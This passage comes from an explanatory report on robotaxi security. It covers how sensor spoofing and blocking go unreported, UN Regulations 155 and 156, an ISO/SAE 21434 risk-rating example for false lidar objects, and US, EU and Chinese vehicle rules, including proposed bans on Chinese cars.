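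A safe stop can work for both attacks and technical failures because the vehicle doesn't have to identify the cause. If its camera and lidar disagree, it can slow down and look for a place to pull over, whether the reason is dirt, a software error or a laser. This is a strong argument for treating safety and security together, but it doesn't hold when an attacker wants the vehicle to stop. If a robber causes the fault, stopping on a dark street is the wrong response, even though it would be right for a broken sensor.

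### Would a crash report reveal an attack?

Many attacks would never appear in crash statistics. If false lidar points make a robotaxi brake and nobody hits it, there is no crash to report. If another car hits it from behind, the crash will probably look like an ordinary rear-end collision in the report, and the following driver may get the blame. The report can include the sudden braking, but the operator has to find out what caused it.

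California also collects data on stops, which could capture some of these cases. It counts a "stoppage event" when a vehicle stands still for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. A person blocking the car with traffic cones, a failed sensor and a power failure can all produce the same entry. Waymo acknowledges that nobody can be certain whether a vehicle needed help unless an expert reviews the event. The company first claimed that its stoppage data from the power failure was confidential and later released the total voluntarily, so outsiders can't count on seeing such figures.

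Regulators depend heavily on what operators tell them. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA about the 2023 accident didn't mention that its vehicle had dragged the pedestrian. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. An operator might be even less willing to volunteer evidence of a successful attack, because the news could frighten passengers and encourage imitators. Outsiders can't completely rule out sabotage in Wuhan because no explanation has been published, although no public evidence points to it.

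Operators have much better information than regulators, but they have to keep it and analyze it properly. An operator could save more data from the seconds around each unexplained stop, including the part of the lidar signal that the sensor normally discards and the messages on the vehicle's internal network. Saving everything from thousands of vehicles would be expensive, so the operator would have to decide in advance which events to save this extra data for.

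Comparing vehicles would probably reveal more than studying each one alone. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for no clear reason on one in 1,000 trips past a certain corner. If three out of ten robotaxis do so there in one evening, the chance of that happening by coincidence is about one in 8 million. The cause could be an attack, but it could also be a fallen branch or a new reflective window, so the operator would have to send someone to look. An attacker who used a different corner each time would be much harder to find.

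## What do laws and technical standards require?

In Europe, a carmaker must get a government authority to approve how it manages cybersecurity risks before it can sell a vehicle. The United States requires no such approval. The European rules mainly cover hacking and barely cover attacks that deceive a working camera or lidar. An operator that finds signs of an attack in its vehicles' data seldom has to tell the public.

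### Approval before sale

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum that writes vehicle regulations, which countries can choose to apply. The EU, the United Kingdom and Japan apply them, but the United States and China don't. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 7, 2024, and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 1, 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

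UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to get two approvals. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding risks, reducing them and responding to attacks. These procedures must cover a vehicle type from development until the last vehicle leaves the road, and the certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer then needs approval for each vehicle type. The authority examines the manufacturer's risk assessment and test results, and tests a vehicle to check that the documented defenses exist.

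At least once a year, the manufacturer must report new attacks to the authority and confirm that its defenses still work. If the reports are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate. Suppliers can't get this approval themselves, so the manufacturer has to identify the risks they introduce and pass security requirements on to them, as the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains.

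Regulation 156 applies the same approach to software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, keep track of which software its vehicles have, and check beforehand whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must return to the old version or reach a safe state. A change to an approved function may need the authority's consent first, which can delay an urgent repair.

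### The list of threats

An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer has to consider, and it covers most of the break-ins described earlier. The entries on unnecessary open ports and weak separation between networks fit the 2015 Jeep attack, and another describes software altered before an otherwise secure update. The list also includes infected USB devices, stolen signing keys, false V2X messages and staff who misuse their access to servers.

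It covers sensors much less thoroughly. It includes false satellite signals and recommends verifying that messages are authentic. Older receivers can't do this, but the manufacturer may use another suitable defense. Another entry covers people who replace a sensor or tamper with what it measures, for example with a magnet.

The annex's closest entry to lidar spoofing is "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors." The defense listed for it is to apply security controls to systems with remote access, which makes sense for a wireless key but does little against a laser at the roadside. Elsewhere, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources, which would help more.

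The list doesn't mention lidar, cameras or road signs. Manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk, so an authority could still ask about them. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components," and a manufacturer could argue that a misleading poster doesn't threaten any component, because the camera records it correctly. ISO 21448, the standard for design limits, excludes deliberate attacks, so possibly neither the regulation nor the standard covers the poster, and neither covers a person standing in front of the car.

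### From a false object to a requirement

Regulation 155 leaves it largely to the manufacturer to decide how to assess risks. Many companies use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021. The following example applies its risk assessment method to a false lidar object, using invented ratings.

The asset is the lidar's point cloud, and the property to protect is its accuracy. The damage would be a rear-end collision after a robotaxi brakes hard on a fast road for an object that isn't there. People could die, so the safety impact is rated "severe," the highest level. The attack path starts with roadside equipment that sends false pulses. The resulting false points must then get through detection, tracking and planning before the vehicle brakes.

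Next, the engineers rate how feasible the attack is. One approach in the standard is to add up points for five kinds of difficulty, so a higher total means a harder attack. The table compares an attacker who has to develop the equipment with one who can get a finished device.

| Difficulty | Developing the equipment | Using a finished device |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 (up to six months) | 1 (up to a week) |
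| Skill | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 (restricted) | 0 (public) |
| Opportunity | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
| Equipment | 7 (custom-made) | 4 (specialized) |
| Total | 37 | 12 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |

An example formula in the standard then combines the two ratings:

risk = 1 + impact × feasibility.

A severe impact counts as 2. The first attacker's very low feasibility counts as 0, which gives a risk of 1, and the second attacker's high feasibility counts as 2, which gives a risk of 5. These are the lowest and highest possible values, even though the lidar and the vehicle are the same in both cases. The low rating is easier to defend for now because Sato's team needed a lot of engineering to build its equipment, but it would be badly out of date if someone began selling a finished device.

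The company then chooses how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk (perhaps by keeping its vehicles off fast roads), reduce it with technical defenses, share it with an insurer or supplier, or accept it. If it chooses to reduce the risk, its goal might be that a false lidar object never causes hard braking. One possible requirement is that the vehicle brakes hard for an object detected by lidar alone only if the next scan confirms it.

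At ten scans per second, that check delays braking by a tenth of a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 meters. Safety engineers therefore have to agree to the requirement before testers try to defeat it.

The method rates how hard an attack is, so it doesn't require an estimate of how many people will attempt one, which nobody knows. But a company can't use the result to estimate how often attacks will happen.

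### Rules for the driving itself

On June 24, 2026, the UNECE forum adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to use a documented safety case and a safety management system to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough.

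The rules for automated driving systems come in two versions. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Governments normally have six months to object to a new regulation, so it probably won't take effect before early 2027. The other version is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can turn into national rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes its requirements for virtual, track and road tests and for monitoring after deployment. A manufacturer could include deceptive signs in those tests, but they mainly cover ordinary driving.

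| | Cybersecurity | Self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulation 155 | Vehicle approval possible since 2022; countries decide where the vehicles may drive |
| Great Britain | Regulation 155 | Automated Vehicles Act of 2024; full system planned for 2027 |
| China | National standard, binding on newly approved models since January 2026 | National and local permits |
| United States | Voluntary federal guidance | No federal approval; state rules |

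China is also tightening its rules for driver assistance. *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that new vehicles with such systems will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. These requirements should help investigators after a crash, but they also mandate remote access, which is what worries foreign governments about Chinese cars.

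### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity. NHTSA can still demand a recall if a security flaw makes a vehicle unsafe, so the main check comes after vehicles are on the road.

The Department of Transportation published a national strategy for self-driving vehicles on September 3, 2026. It creates no binding duties (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance on topics including remote operations and over-the-air updates. It is also working on minimum performance standards, but the next step is only a request for comments, so a binding rule is probably years away.

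Congress has not passed a general self-driving law. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards by September 2027 and override state restrictions, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, and that Representative Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, voted against it.

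The transportation bill that would keep remote truck staff in the country has broader support. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe several other provisions:

- Makers of driverless trucks would have to show in a safety case that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones.
- The Transportation Department and recipients of federal funds couldn't buy lidar from "countries of concern."
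- The government would study the cybersecurity and physical risks of new transportation technology.

Petitioners were still urging Democrats to abandon the bill in mid-November, according to Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026).

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles, under a standing order that it kept in its 2025 policy framework. The order doesn't cover attacks that cause no crash.

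States control much of the rest. In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from the DMV to run driverless vehicles and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. For its permit, the DMV has required companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and false control commands, so it relies on the companies' own assessments. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles.

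### Who should do the testing?

The main argument for mandatory outside testing is that companies overlook security flaws. Independent researchers found the ones in the Jeep, the Leaf, and the Kia and Subaru websites. Companies also have a financial interest in rating risks as low. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that without regulation, life-saving technology usually reaches only people who pay extra for it (Brooks (2026)). He was speaking of safety in general, but buyers are even less able to judge a car's security than its safety.

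The argument for company-led testing is that a company knows its own software best and can test every new version. An outside examiner approves a vehicle at one point in time, while a robotaxi's software may change many times a year. Few public authorities have staff who know how to attack a lidar. If the official test never changes, companies may also prepare for it instead of for real attackers.

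Regulation 155 is a compromise, because the company does most of the testing and the authority checks a sample. Suppose that a vehicle has 40 defenses, four of them don't work, and the examiners test five at random. The chance that they find at least one of the bad ones is

1 − (36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36) ≈ 43%.

The examiners can do better by concentrating on the greatest risks, as the regulation requires, but they start from the manufacturer's own ratings. If the manufacturer rated the risk of lidar spoofing as 1, the examiners may never test it.

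An authority could fix this by choosing some of the attacks itself and repeating the tests after major software changes. It would need to hire specialists and keep the results secret until the company had fixed any flaws. That would be expensive, but much cheaper than testing everything. It would also produce evidence about complete commercial vehicles, which is now almost entirely missing.

### Banning vehicles by origin

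The US Commerce Department restricts connected vehicles with links to China or Russia. Its rule took effect on March 17, 2025, in stages:

- From model year 2027, it bans vehicles whose communication or automated driving software comes from companies linked to either country. It also bars carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling new connected cars, even if they build them in the United States.
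- From model year 2030, it bans communication hardware with such links. For parts without a model year, the date is January 1, 2029.

The rule covers self-driving software but not the lidar itself. Companies can ask for exceptions, and Ford applied for one to keep importing its Chinese-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by the Chinese company Geely, was refused an exception even though it builds one of its models in South Carolina (Popa, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*, 2026). Volvo, which Geely also controls, is allowed to keep selling its cars.

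Congress may soon go further and ban Chinese vehicles for 15 years. In early December 2026, members of both parties and both chambers agreed on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would impose the ban and let the Commerce Department extend it five years at a time. The House planned to vote the following week under rules that require a two-thirds majority, according to Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*.

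The best security argument for a ban is that inspection has limits. An inspector examines the software in the car that day, may miss a hidden function, and can't stop the manufacturer from replacing the software overnight. Senator Elissa Slotkin, one of the bill's sponsors, calls a Chinese car "a driving spy machine on wheels," stressing surveillance rather than sabotage.

But ownership is a crude measure of that danger. A September version of the bill would have barred companies with more than 15% Chinese ownership, which could have included Mercedes-Benz, according to *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections* (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026). Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of Mercedes but play no active part in running it. Senator Ted Cruz also called for a narrower bill. A ban also does nothing about careless security, and the worst flaws described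 earlier were in cars from American, Japanese and Korean brands.

The sponsors also have economic reasons for the ban. Their joint statement, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), discusses subsidies and jobs at least as much as security. Protecting jobs may be a good reason for a ban, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the cars are.

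The most useful security question is who can send software or commands to the vehicle after the sale. If a foreign company can, inspection alone is weak protection, and a restriction is reasonable. If the buyer removes the wireless systems and controls all updates, as Waymo says it does with its Chinese-built vans, inspection can provide much better protection. The Commerce rule partly reflects this difference by focusing on communications and driving software, but its ban on carmakers under Chinese control depends on ownership alone.

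### Attacks that nobody has to publish

None of these rules requires an operator to publicly disclose attacks on its vehicles. The yearly reports under Regulation 155 go to the authority. Larger carmakers in the EU must also warn a national authority within 24 hours of a significant cyber incident, but that warning isn't public either. NHTSA proposed a voluntary program of reporting and public disclosure for self-driving companies, but withdrew it in 2026 after deciding that newer policies served its aims better, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

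Keeping some details secret makes sense, because a description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But an operator could still publish yearly figures, such as how often people blocked, damaged or broke into its vehicles per million miles.

The rules also barely cover passengers whose vehicle is surrounded. The transportation bill would set up a committee to consider how people in commercial vehicles could safely stop the vehicle and get out. Being able to do so would help during a fire or a software fault, but Doug Fulop needed the car he was in to drive away, because it had already stopped and an attacker was pounding on its windows.
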